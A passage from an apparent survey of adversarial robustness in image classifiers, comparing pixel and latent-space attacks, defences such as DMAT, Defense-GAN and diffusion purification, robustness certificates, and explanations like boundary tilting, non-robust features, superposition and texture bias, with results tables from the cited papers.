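| MNIST | 3.92% / 10.74% | 95.51% / 15.53% | 2.11% / 96.78% | 95.70% / 96.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.39% / 3.41% | 50.18% / 8.51% | 3.21% / 26.66% | 49.77% / 28.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.31% / 0.34% | 27.27% / 4.18% | 1.21% / 10.75% | 25.55% / 10.12% |
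| OM-ImageNet | 0.00% / 0.26% | 38.88% / 7.23% | 0.25% / 27.53% | 37.86% / 20.53% |

(For latent training on OM-ImageNet, Xiao and colleagues print 0.03% under PGD. Lin and colleagues have 0.25%, and 0.03% belongs to a neighbouring row of their table.)

The two numbers in a cell are not directly comparable, because the limits on pixel changes and latent changes are in different units. If the generator were rewritten so that each picture came from a code twice as large, the same latent limit would allow half as much change. The gap between 50.18% and 8.51% therefore doesn't show that the latent attack is stronger.

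On CIFAR-10, PGD training raised accuracy by 45 points under PGD but by only 5 under the latent attack. Latent training raised accuracy by 23 points under the latent attack and slightly lowered it under PGD. On the other datasets too, each kind of training helped a lot against its own attack and hardly at all against the other.

Training on both attacks gave most of the protection of each. It nearly solved the problem on MNIST, but on OM-ImageNet accuracy under the latent attack was 7 points lower than with latent training alone. An attacker who can choose between the two attacks would pick the more effective one for each image, so accuracy against that attacker is at most the lower number in the cell.

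The low accuracy under latent attacks on CIFAR-10 may be partly due to a poor generator. Xiao and colleagues found that even small changes to the latent code blurred the pictures, so they limited the changes to 0.1. They give no accuracy for unattacked pictures passed through the generator, so it is unclear how many of the errors came from the blur.

### Keeping both attacks in one norm ball

Xiao and colleagues compared on-manifold and off-manifold attacks on the same scale by running L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in direction. Attacks along the directions in which the images vary most stood in for on-manifold attacks, and attacks along the directions of least variation stood in for off-manifold ones. On a normally trained network, the on-manifold attacks did more harm.

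Xiao and colleagues conclude that an adversarially trained network is robust to off-manifold attacks and less robust to on-manifold ones, but the accuracies they report in the text show the opposite. Accuracy is 58.74% for the 1,000 directions of least variation (off-manifold) and 66.43% for the 1,000 directions of greatest variation (on-manifold). They probably swapped the two labels, since the same sentence first mentions the directions in the other order.

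A second, more serious inconsistency is that the same network has a reported accuracy of 73.22% under PGD with no restriction on direction, which is higher than its accuracy under the restricted attacks. An unrestricted attack can make every change that a restricted one can, so at the same L2 limit it should leave the network with lower accuracy. The restricted attacks may have had a larger limit. Until someone explains the difference, this experiment is poor evidence about adversarially trained networks, and the cross-tests support the claim better.

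Xiao and colleagues also trained classifiers on the restricted attacks. Training along the 100 directions of greatest variation gave the best accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 96.17%, but did not improve robustness to unrestricted PGD. In *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues likewise propose that on-manifold examples improve accuracy on new data, while off-manifold examples improve robustness.

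### Why pixel training might neglect the manifold

Xiao and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, using an artificial problem for which they can calculate the best attack and defence exactly. Each class is a Gaussian cloud of points, one centred at μ and the other at −μ. Each cloud has variance λᵢ along direction i. Directions with a large λᵢ run along the manifold, and directions with λᵢ close to zero point off it.

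The model learns the centre and the variances of the cloud. Its loss is high for points that the learned cloud makes improbable. The attacker moves a point x by Δ to raise the loss, and pays a price of L/2 times the squared length of the move. The best move along direction i is

Δᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / (Lλᵢ − 1)

Suppose two directions have variances of 1 and 0.01, and L is 200. A typical point lies 1 unit from the centre along the wide direction and 0.1 units along the narrow one.

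| Direction | Divisor, Lλᵢ − 1 | Typical distance from centre | Attack moves it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, λ = 1 | 199 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Narrow, λ = 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The attack goes almost entirely in the narrow direction, because a small step there takes the point to somewhere the data hardly ever go.

Adversarial training then makes the learned cloud wider to cover the attacked points. It multiplies each variance by

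½ + 1/(Lλᵢ) + √(¼ + 1/(Lλᵢ))

With the same numbers, the variance grows by 87% in the narrow direction, off the manifold, and by 1% in the wide direction, along it, so the model has adapted almost entirely to changes off the manifold.

An attack through a generator behaves differently. In this problem the generator is linear, and one unit of code moves the point further along a wide direction than along a narrow one. When the data lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold, the best latent attack moves the point away from the centre by the same percentage along every direction of the manifold, and not at all off it. Training on it widens the cloud by the same factor in all of those directions. The harm is also proportional to the number of dimensions of the manifold. (The paper gives its order as q/L² for q dimensions, but the formula in its proof shrinks only as q/L when L is large.)

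There is some sign of this in real images. Xiao and colleagues measured how much sets of attacked MNIST and CIFAR-10 images varied in each direction. The images from PGD-trained networks varied more than the originals in the directions where the originals vary least, and those from networks trained on latent attacks varied more in the ten directions where the originals vary most.

However, the attacker in this problem tries to make points improbable, not misclassified. It always pushes a point away from the centre of its own class, which for half of all points is also away from the boundary with the other class. The theory also predicts that attacks off the manifold do far more harm, without limit as the narrowest variance approaches zero, but in the experiment on normally trained networks, the directions of greatest variation did more harm. The theory therefore gives a plausible reason why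 PGD training does not cover the manifold, but it does not explain the networks' actual errors.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026) attribute more of the vulnerability to off-manifold directions, where they say training converges poorly.

### Dual manifold adversarial training

If each kind of training misses the other attack, a natural response is to use both. Lin and colleagues named this approach dual manifold adversarial training, or DMAT. They first needed images with known latent codes, so they built OM-ImageNet:

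1. Select 69,480 training photographs and 7,200 test photographs from ten groups of ImageNet classes, with equal numbers in each group.
2. Train StyleGAN on the training photographs. Its second stage, g, turns a style code w into a picture.
3. For each photograph x, search for the code that reproduces it best, by minimising LPIPS(g(w), x) + ‖g(w) − x‖₁. The second term adds up the absolute pixel differences.
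4. Replace the photograph with g(w) and keep its label.

Every picture in the new dataset therefore lies exactly on the generator's manifold. Lin and colleagues call the manifold information exact, which is true of these pictures but not of the original photographs.

DMAT trains a classifier f by minimising the sum of two worst cases:

min over θ of Σ { max over ‖δ‖∞ < ε of L(f(g(w) + δ), y) + max over ‖λ‖∞ < η of L(f(g(w + λ)), y) }

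The first attack changes the pixels by δ, with a limit ε of 4/255. The second changes the code by λ, with a limit η of 0.02. For each batch, the trainer runs five steps of PGD on the pixels and five on the code, then updates the network using both sets of attacked pictures. Testing uses 50 steps of each attack.

A picture altered by a latent attack keeps its true label only if a latent change of 0.02 is too small to change the subject. Stutz and colleagues had a stronger safeguard because they used a separate generator for each class.

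DMAT improved accuracy on ordinary test pictures from 74.72% with normal training to 77.96%, whereas PGD training lowered it to 73.31%. Under PGD, DMAT's accuracy was only a point below that of PGD training. Under the latent attack, its accuracy was 20.53%, nearly three times as high as with PGD training, but the network still misclassified about four out of five pictures.

Adding the latent attack to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, also raised accuracy under that attack from 8.92% to 26.82%, but lowered accuracy under PGD from 46.06% to 42.57%.

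Passing both tests separately doesn't guarantee robustness to every change of similar size. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* divides the risk of an attack into two parts, one for changes along the manifold and one for changes at right angles to it. It proves that these two risks bound the ordinary adversarial risk from above and below, but that the ordinary risk can be above zero even when both are zero. It suggests that a defender might improve robustness by concentrating on changes at right angles to the manifold, which is nearly the opposite of what Xiao and colleagues conclude.

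### Attacks that the defender did not train on

A real attacker could use attacks other than the two in DMAT, so Lin and colleagues tried seven more from a 2019 benchmark by Kang, Sun and colleagues, *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries*. The fog attack adds haze, the snow attack adds flakes, and the elastic attack warps the picture. The Gabor attack adds striped noise, and the JPEG attack alters the picture's JPEG-encoded form. The last two attacks are norm-bounded. One limits the L2 norm of the changes, and the other limits the L1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

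The table gives accuracy on OM-ImageNet.

| Attack | Normal training | PGD training | Latent training | DMAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.03% | 19.76% | 22.39% | 31.78% |
| Snow | 0.06% | 46.39% | 28.38% | 51.19% |
| Elastic | 1.20% | 50.32% | 48.74% | 56.09% |
| Gabor | 0.03% | 50.43% | 5.19% | 51.61% |
| JPEG | 0.00% | 10.23% | 0.49% | 14.31% |
| L2 | 1.70% | 41.98% | 5.92% | 51.36% |
| L1 | 0.00% | 21.21% | 14.67% | 29.68% |

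The robustness gained from latent training carried over mainly to attacks that change a picture in ways similar to those used in training. Latent training did about as well as PGD training against warping and slightly better against fog, both of which make broad, smooth changes that a generator can also produce. It gave very little protection against stripes and JPEG changes, which alter fine detail, and almost no protection against L-infinity PGD.

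DMAT did best on all seven attacks, although it beat PGD training by only about one percentage point on the Gabor attack, and its accuracy under fog was below a third. Lin and colleagues also left out the benchmark's strongest settings, because they counted any wrong label as a successful attack and the benchmark was designed for attacks with a harder goal.

They repeated the tests on the original photographs, which are probably off the generator's manifold.

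| Test on original photographs | PGD training | Latent training | DMAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.08% | 73.88% | 74.72% |
| PGD | 37.32% | 0.35% | 34.63% |
| Fog | 23.28% | 32.34% | 36.25% |
| Snow | 45.88% | 36.66% | 50.56% |
| Elastic | 46.72% | 46.50% | 54.14% |
| Gabor | 46.17% | 7.25% | 45.39% |
| JPEG | 9.00% | 0.52% | 13.29% |
| L2 | 39.72% | 8.38% | 48.42% |

Most of the gains survived, so DMAT had not simply learned the peculiarities of StyleGAN's pictures. (The paper's L1 figures for all the attack-trained networks are identical in the two tests, which is probably a copying error.)

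The NeurIPS 2020 meta-reviewer of *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* called the dataset an interesting idea but did not believe that the defence works. The meta-reviewer gave no specific flaw. One reason for caution is that the seven extra attacks were not designed to exploit weaknesses in DMAT.

A different way to cover many attacks at once is to train on one large set of changes. Perceptual adversarial training, from Laidlaw and colleagues, uses the LPIPS measure in place of a norm ball:

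min over θ of E[ max over d(x, x̃) ≤ ε of L(f(x̃), y) ]

where d is the LPIPS distance. A single LPIPS limit can admit faint noise, a change of colour and a slight warp, so the trainer does not have to list them. The drawback is that a larger set is harder to defend, and Laidlaw and colleagues' own attack still fooled networks trained this way almost every time.

### Projecting images back to the manifold

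Instead of retraining the classifier, a defender can clean the image first. Defense-GAN, which Samangouei and colleagues introduced in 2018, does this with a generator G:

1. Start from several random codes and adjust each one to bring G(z) as close as possible to the incoming image x.
2. Keep the closest picture, G(z*).
3. Give G(z*) to the classifier instead of x.

Ideally, the generator cannot reproduce an attacker's noise, so the noise disappears. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that also rejects any image too far from its nearest generated image.

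The defence seemed strong partly because the search in step 1 hides the gradient. PGD relies on calculating how the classifier's loss responds to a change in the pixels, which is hard to do through hundreds of search steps. Samangouei and colleagues reported 96% accuracy on attacked MNIST digits. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then approximated the missing gradient and reduced the accuracy to 55%.

Jalal and colleagues reduced it to 3%. They avoided the gradient problem by attacking the code instead of the pixels. For a digit x with label y, they solved

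max over z of E[ L( C(G(z) + σ·τ/‖τ‖), y ) ], with ‖G(z) − x‖₂ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

where C is the classifier and τ is random noise. The result is a misclassified picture that the generator can draw and that is still close to the original digit. The noise is there because Defense-GAN's search seldom recovers exactly the code that the attacker chose. Averaging over noisy copies favours pictures whose near neighbours are also misclassified.

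Accuracy was 3% when the defender searched thoroughly, taking 20,000 steps from each of 20 starting points. Samangouei and colleagues had used only 200 steps from 10 starting points, which made the cleaned pictures less predictable. To compensate, Jalal and colleagues tried several noise levels σ for each digit, which reduced accuracy to 5%.

As written, the formula for the distance limit in this test allows an L2 distance of 0.0051 × 784, or about 4.0. Goodfellow's 4 and 9 were only 2.83 apart, so some of the attacked digits may really have changed class, and 3% may slightly understate the defence's accuracy. But a looser limit cannot explain the fall from 55%, because Athalye and colleagues' attack moved the digits by the same distance on average, and Jalal and colleagues used that average as their maximum.

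The attack works because projection does nothing to a picture that is already on the generator's manifold. If x′ = G(ẑ), the closest picture that the generator can draw is x′ itself, at a distance of zero. The defence then returns

C(G(z*)) = C(x′)

which is the same wrong answer as before. A better generator would not help, because a perfect one would also reproduce every natural picture that the classifier gets wrong. Projection can only remove the part of an attack that lies off the manifold.

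### Using the latent attack in training

Jalal and colleagues concluded that the classifier itself has to be robust on the generator's manifold. For training, they used a more powerful search that chooses both pictures in a pair:

max over z, z′ of L( C(G(z)), C(G(z′)) ), with ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖₂ no larger than a set limit

The attack finds two generated pictures that look alike but that the classifier labels differently. Neither has to resemble a training image. The limit on the distance between the two pictures comes from the triangle inequality. If two real images are ε apart, and each is within η of a picture the generator can draw, those two generated pictures are at most ε + 2η apart. A classifier that treats all such pairs alike should therefore also treat the real images alike.

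They began with an MNIST network adversarially trained using Mądry and colleagues' method and an L2 limit of 1.5. They updated it once on a batch of 50 pairs, returned to ordinary adversarial training for five passes through the data, and repeated this cycle about ten times. If they used batches of pairs more often, the classifier could fit flaws in the generator's pictures until its accuracy was close to chance.

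| Training | Accuracy under PGD, L2 limit 1.5 | Accuracy under PGD, L2 limit 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 89.93% | 76.09% |
| TRADES | 91.88% | 69.59% |
| With latent pairs | 96.26% | 95.21% |

This looks like an exception to the cross-tests, in which latent training did not improve robustness to PGD. Unlike in those tests, the pairs here must be close in pixel distance, and most of the training still uses PGD images.

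The result in the last row also needs a stronger test. Accuracy fell by only one point when the limit rose from 1.5 to 2.5, compared with 14 points for the original method. This could mean that the network is robust, or that its gradients are unhelpful to PGD, as Defense-GAN's were. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 40 gave almost the same figures, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation, because the longer attack relies on the same gradients.

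On CelebA, where the classifier had to label faces male or female, the search for pairs often found faces with features of both classes. The two faces in a pair might differ by a trace of facial hair or slightly wider eyes. After the extra training, the share of valid pairs that got two different labels fell from 57% to 22%. For the many borderline faces, a less confident answer may be more appropriate than a robust one.

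### Diffusion purification

Later defences replaced the GAN with a diffusion model. Diffusion purification adds noise to the input image, then denoises it to recover a clean picture for the classifier. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's changes while leaving the subject visible. More noise removes larger changes but also more of the subject.

Purification, unlike Defense-GAN, changes a picture even when it is already plausible. The random noise may move a misclassified picture slightly along the manifold to a nearby one that the classifier gets right. This could help if the errors occupy small, isolated regions. But the denoiser has no information about the correct label, and it is unlikely to undo a restyled coat or a new background, because changes that large can survive the noise along with the rest of the picture.

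Randomness also makes the defence hard to test. The gradient differs on each run, so a simple attack can fail even when the classifier is vulnerable. An attacker can average over many runs, as Jalal and colleagues did with their noisy copies. Huang and colleagues cite two re-evaluations from 2024 that found purification vulnerable to attacks adapted to it. RobustBench, a widely used ranking of robust classifiers, excludes defences that rely on randomness or an optimisation loop at test time, because adaptive attacks have broken so many of them. Its leading entries therefore use adversarial training.

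A diffusion model can also act as the classifier. It adds noise to a picture, denoises it once for each class, and chooses the class whose reconstruction is closest to the original. Huang and colleagues note that such classifiers make mistakes that are more like people's and rely less on accidental associations, such as an animal's usual background. Both properties are useful against semantic changes. But the computation required grows with the number of classes, so even a full test on ImageNet's thousand classes is impractical.

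Researchers have also used projection during training. *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) combines adversarial training with an autoencoder that pulls attacked images closer to normal ones, making their labels easier for the classifier to learn. The paper reports better robustness than earlier adversarial training methods. Such an autoencoder still has nothing to correct when the attacked image is already normal.

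### Certificates for semantic changes

These results all depend on which attacks were tried. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the classifier's answer. The set is usually a norm ball, and the proof does not cover changes outside it. PixelDP has such a certificate, but its accuracy fell to 0% under the style attack by Xu and colleagues.

A certificate can cover a semantic change if the change has a numerical setting. Brightness is the simplest example. Suppose a classifier adds a random amount to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, labels the result, repeats this many times and takes a vote. This is a one-dimensional version of randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019. If the winning label has a share p of the votes, brightening or darkening the whole picture cannot change the outcome as long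 as the shift is less than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.95, the limit is 0.2 × 1.645, or about 0.33. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that is an L2 distance of about 128, ten times the largest L2 distance possible within an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255.

The guarantee is wide in one direction and has no width in any other. It covers uniform brightening and nothing else, so adding a faint texture at the same time would void it. It also requires that two shifts add up to one, which fails once bright areas reach the maximum value and lose their detail. (In practice the defender estimates p from a limited number of votes, so the guarantee holds with high probability.)

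The same method could cover several settings at once, but an art style doesn't come with a short list of settings. A generator's code is such a list, so a defender could change the code at random many times and take a vote over the classifier's predictions. The resulting certificate would cover only pictures that the generator can produce, and it would assume that the defender recovers the right code for each incoming picture. That assumption is not safe, because Defense-GAN's search for the code is unreliable.

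Lin and colleagues cite certificates for other sets of perturbations, including printed patches and changes to a few pixels. Huang and colleagues point out that certified classifiers are often slow, or less robust in practice than adversarially trained ones.

### Norm-bounded defences in 2026

Defences against small pixel changes have improved a great deal. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 had a robust accuracy of 46% when each pixel could change by up to 8/255. In 2026, Huang and colleagues reached 72.03% at the same limit, with 95.13% accuracy on unattacked images. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, they reached 56.42% robust accuracy and 76.30% on unattacked images. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone.

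Much of the progress came from diffusion models, which supply extra training pictures. The best CIFAR-10 network trained on 50 million of them. Huang and colleagues added a second use. During adversarial training, a frozen diffusion model processes a slightly noisy copy of each unattacked image, and an extra loss term encourages the classifier's features for the attacked image to match the diffusion model's:

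L_total = L_adversarial − 1.2 × similarity

This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.31% to 72.03%. On a smaller network, replacing the features from a model trained to generate images with features from a classifier trained on noisy images lowered robust accuracy from 64.09% to 62.62%, which was worse than using no matching.

Their results also show that robustness may not carry over from one norm to another. The networks below were trained on ImageNet with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. Huang and colleagues also tested them with an L2 limit of 2.0, which was not used in training.

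| Network | Training | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Adversarial | 51.62% | 53.26% |
| Vision transformer | With generated pictures | 54.88% | 50.75% |
| Vision transformer | With generated pictures and feature matching | 55.53% | 55.81% |
| ConvNeXt | Adversarial | 49.40% | 40.01% |
| ConvNeXt | With generated pictures | 54.34% | 43.54% |
| ConvNeXt | With generated pictures and feature matching | 56.42% | 47.64% |

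Generated pictures made the vision transformer more robust to L-infinity changes and less robust to L2 changes. With feature matching, ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, was slightly better than the transformer on the L-infinity test and 8 points worse on the L2 test. Ranking these two models by one norm would therefore give the wrong order for the other, even though both attacks make small changes to pixels.

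Feature matching improved both figures for both networks, usually more against the L2 attack, so it is a promising candidate for tests with larger changes. But the main experiments use only norm-bounded attacks, so the 72% and 56% are not estimates of accuracy under a latent-code or style attack. The closest available evidence that such attacks might still succeed is in *SCOOTER*, where Natural Color Fool nearly always fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 just by recolouring photographs.

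## Explanations of the gap between pixel and semantic robustness

Researchers have proposed many explanations for adversarial examples, mostly with pixel attacks in mind. An explanation of why pixel robustness does not lead to semantic robustness must also cover errors on the image manifold and errors caused by style changes.

### Leaving the manifold

The simplest explanation, the off-manifold view, is that classifiers fail where they had no training images. Szegedy and colleagues pictured these errors as tiny pockets scattered densely through image space, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. Tanay and Griffin (2016) object in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that this analogy doesn't explain why a network would learn such a strange rule.

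Tanay and Griffin also reject Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many small changes add up in a large image. The classifier's total for the unaltered image also grows with the number of pixels, so the attack's effect doesn't grow relative to that total. Tanay and Griffin enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and attacked a linear classifier. The L2 change needed to fool it on 99% of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the width of the image, and was no less noticeable.

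Their own explanation is boundary tilting. Suppose that two numbers describe every picture. The first is −1 for cats and 1 for dogs, and the second varies only between −0.01 and 0.01 in both classes. Both of these rules label every picture correctly:

| Rule for "dog" | Distance from a dog at (1, 0) to the boundary |
|---|---|
| first number > 0 | 1 |
| first number + 50 × second number > 0 | 0.02 |

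The tilted rule works on real pictures because its extra term never exceeds 0.5 for them. But an attacker can cross the boundary by lowering the second number by just over 0.02, to a value that no real picture has. A boundary can therefore separate the classes perfectly on the manifold and still lie very close to the manifold. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments with linear classifiers, stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced the tilt. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training also reduces the tilt in deep networks.

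Boundary tilting fits the off-manifold errors well. It explains why a tiny change can cause a misclassification, and why Kindermans and Staats could prevent most of these errors by adding pixel noise to their training drawings.

Boundary tilting explains errors on the manifold much less well. If a classifier's boundary crosses the manifold where the true classes meet, moving along the manifold should cause errors only near that crossing. Neither sphere in Gilmer and colleagues' dataset contains a true class boundary, yet their attack found errors on the spheres. Xiao and colleagues' L2 attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network also did more harm along the directions in which images vary most, whereas a tilt along low-variance directions should make attacks in those directions more harmful.

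Leaving the manifold can explain errors on only some style-altered images. An error on a cat covered in patchwork is unsurprising, because the image is far from anything in an ordinary training set. But an umbrella recoloured from red to blue is still an ordinary photograph, so an error on it must have another explanation.

### Predictive features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks err because they rely on patterns that really do predict the label. A feature, in their terms, is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if, for some ρ > 0,

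E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst allowed change δ. That means that, for some γ > 0,

E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

where Δ(x) is the set of allowed changes. A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. Training for accuracy alone rewards a network for using either kind.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building new training sets from CIFAR-10:

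- **Mostly robust features.** They started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network's last-layer activations matched those for the image they wanted to replace. A new network, trained normally on the results, was fairly robust. When they used an ordinary network's activations instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.
- **Only non-robust features.** They changed each image slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a different label, then kept that label. To a person, the whole training set looks mislabelled. A network trained on it still did well on ordinary test images.

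The result from the mislabelled set counts against any version of boundary tilting in which the tilt is arbitrary, because the new network would have learned nothing useful if the attacked directions held no information about the classes. The result may also explain why attacks transfer, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar faint patterns.

It is less clear what these patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, arguing that a really useful feature should also help a network learn good general representations. Some attacks don't use such features at all. Ilyas and colleagues cite one by Nakkiran, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created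 Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one particular set of weights.

The definition does not require the allowed changes to be small. The green of a golf course is a useful but non-robust sign of a golf cart if Δ contains every plausible recolouring, and the collar of a pullover may be useful but non-robust in the same way if Δ contains moves along the manifold. On this reading, each kind of adversarial training discourages reliance on the features that are fragile under its own set of changes, but not on others. That fits the cross-tests, where training on one attack often gave little protection against another.

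The extension is almost too easy, though, because any error can be attributed to some fragile feature without evidence that the feature predicts labels on ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues' experiments provide this evidence only for small pixel changes.

### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore and colleagues look at the whole set of images that a network accepts as a cat, most of which are nothing like a photograph. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class:

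{ x : p(cat | x) > 0.9 }

To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is more than 90% confident. They then measure how widely the samples spread with the participation ratio,

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along direction j. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, it is only 1.4, because one direction dominates.

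| Images | Participation ratio | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | 3,072 |
| Accepted by an ordinary CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 | 3,072 |
| Accepted by the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | 3,072 |
| Real ImageNet photographs of one class | about 20 | 150,528 |
| Accepted by an ordinary ResNet-50 | over 130,000 | 150,528 |

Salvatore and colleagues found the same in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The ratio was above 135,000 both for images that CLIP matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" and for images it matched to a string of random letters. They call the mismatch exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

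One explanation of adversarial examples is that a perceptual manifold that fills nearly all of image space must pass close to every image. In a simplified version that replaces the manifold with an ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises from a few to 3,072. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is four times the largest L2 change allowed by the usual CIFAR-10 limit. The simplified version therefore reproduces the trend but not the size of real adversarial changes.

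The account differs from two others that are also based on high dimension. The sphere theorem concerns the dimension of the data, and *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* derives limits in the space of all pixel arrays. For CIFAR-10, neither dimension depends on the network being tested. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to over 70%. As robust accuracy rose, the participation ratio fell and the distance from random noise to the perceptual manifold increased. In the most robust networks, a few classes with ratios of around 80 to 140 gave samples recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer. One network with 43% robust accuracy still had ratios of 1,397 or more, and its samples looked like noise.

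The evidence is a correlation, and the sampling method produces part of it. The search starts from noise, which varies in every direction. If the accepted set is close by, the search stops almost at once and the sample is still mostly noise, with a ratio near the maximum. The dimension and distance results are therefore not independent. The ratio is also not a literal count of dimensions. A network's confidence changes smoothly, so an image above the threshold can move slightly in any of the 3,072 directions and stay above it, however robust the network is.

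Real photographs of cats are a small part of what people accept as cats, which also includes grainy photographs, sketches and cats made of patchwork. Pixel attacks work because the network's set of "cat" images is far too large. But the set also leaves out images it should contain, such as a restyled cat that the network classifies as "crazy quilt", and shrinking the set would not add them.

Exponential misalignment thus predicts abundant errors off the manifold. It allows for errors on the manifold but does not predict how common they should be, and it makes no clear prediction about style. Salvatore and colleagues report robust accuracy only for L-infinity attacks. Their 18 networks include one trained with TRADES, and Xu and colleagues' style attack defeated a TRADES-trained network. Either the reduction in dimension was too small to help, or reducing dimension does not protect against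 style attacks.

### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that adversarial examples arise from how a network stores information. A layer with n units can represent n features in directions at right angles. If most features are absent from most images, the layer can represent many more by letting the directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. It causes interference, in which an active feature makes the features that overlap with it seem slightly active too.

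On ordinary images, few features are active together, and the network can learn to ignore the small false signals. An attacker can make them add up. Suppose that 100 features each overlap with the "dog" feature by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to "dog", but all 100 together add

100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5

The same technique works in the next layer. The resulting change looks like noise because the features involved share only their overlap with the target.

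Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. These networks superpose more features when the features are rarer in the training data, so Gorton and Lewis could control superposition by changing how rare the features were. Vulnerability to L2 attacks mostly rose with superposition, apart from a dip when features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but some of the networks trained this way were more robust than their remaining superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the overlaps between features seems to matter as well as the amount.

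Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a real image network. For ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. The autoencoders worked better on more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated 126 of the autoencoder's features on average, and images perturbed with PGD activated 351.

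There is at least one other possible reason for the better reconstructions, although the researchers could think of none. A network that has learned to ignore faint patterns may have fewer things to represent, whether or not its representations of them overlap. Non-robust features would then give the same result.

The superposition explanation predicts errors off the manifold, where an attacker can activate combinations of features that never occur together in photographs. On the manifold, harmful combinations should be rare but not impossible, so a search might find errors that random testing misses. The prediction for style changes is unclear, because a new texture could activate many features at once or legitimately activate a few, and Gorton and Lewis tested only attacks that perturb the input slightly.

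### The boundary around an image

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the shortest change to each that made a network misclassify the image. They then searched for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. They also tried random mixtures of those directions.

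The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. The changes to the image were still hard to see in the 50th direction for an ordinary network, but became noticeable at about the 20th for an adversarially trained one. This is strong evidence against isolated pockets. It is consistent with both boundary tilting and exponential misalignment, which each imply that the boundary stays close over a wide region.

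Adversarial training moved the decision boundary further from the image and flattened it, but in most cases it also brought more classes close to the image. In an ordinary network, the nearest wrong classes tend to be related in meaning to the correct one. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training weakened this relationship, so in this respect greater pixel robustness did not bring the network closer to human perception.

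These measurements describe the neighbourhood of an image in pixel space, and a restyled photograph is usually well outside it. They also don't show which errors a particular attack can reach. In *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, Huang (2026) formally separates two questions: how much of the data manifold lies within a given distance of the boundary, and whether a given method can reach that region. Defense-GAN shows why the distinction matters, since a later attack found errors that an earlier one had missed.

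### Texture bias

The best-known explanation developed for style, unlike those discussed so far, comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used Gatys and colleagues' style transfer to make 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as a cat with elephant skin, and had people and networks classify each into one of 16 categories.

When people chose either the shape or the texture category, they chose shape 95.9% of the time. The corresponding shares were 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16 and 42.9% for AlexNet. These shares exclude answers that matched neither category, and many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

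To test whether training was responsible, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with each image repainted in a random painting style so that texture no longer indicates the class. The table gives the share of test images whose correct label was among the network's top five predictions.

| Network | Trained on | Ordinary images | Stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 92.9% | 16.4% |
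| ResNet-50 | Stylised | 82.6% | 79.0% |
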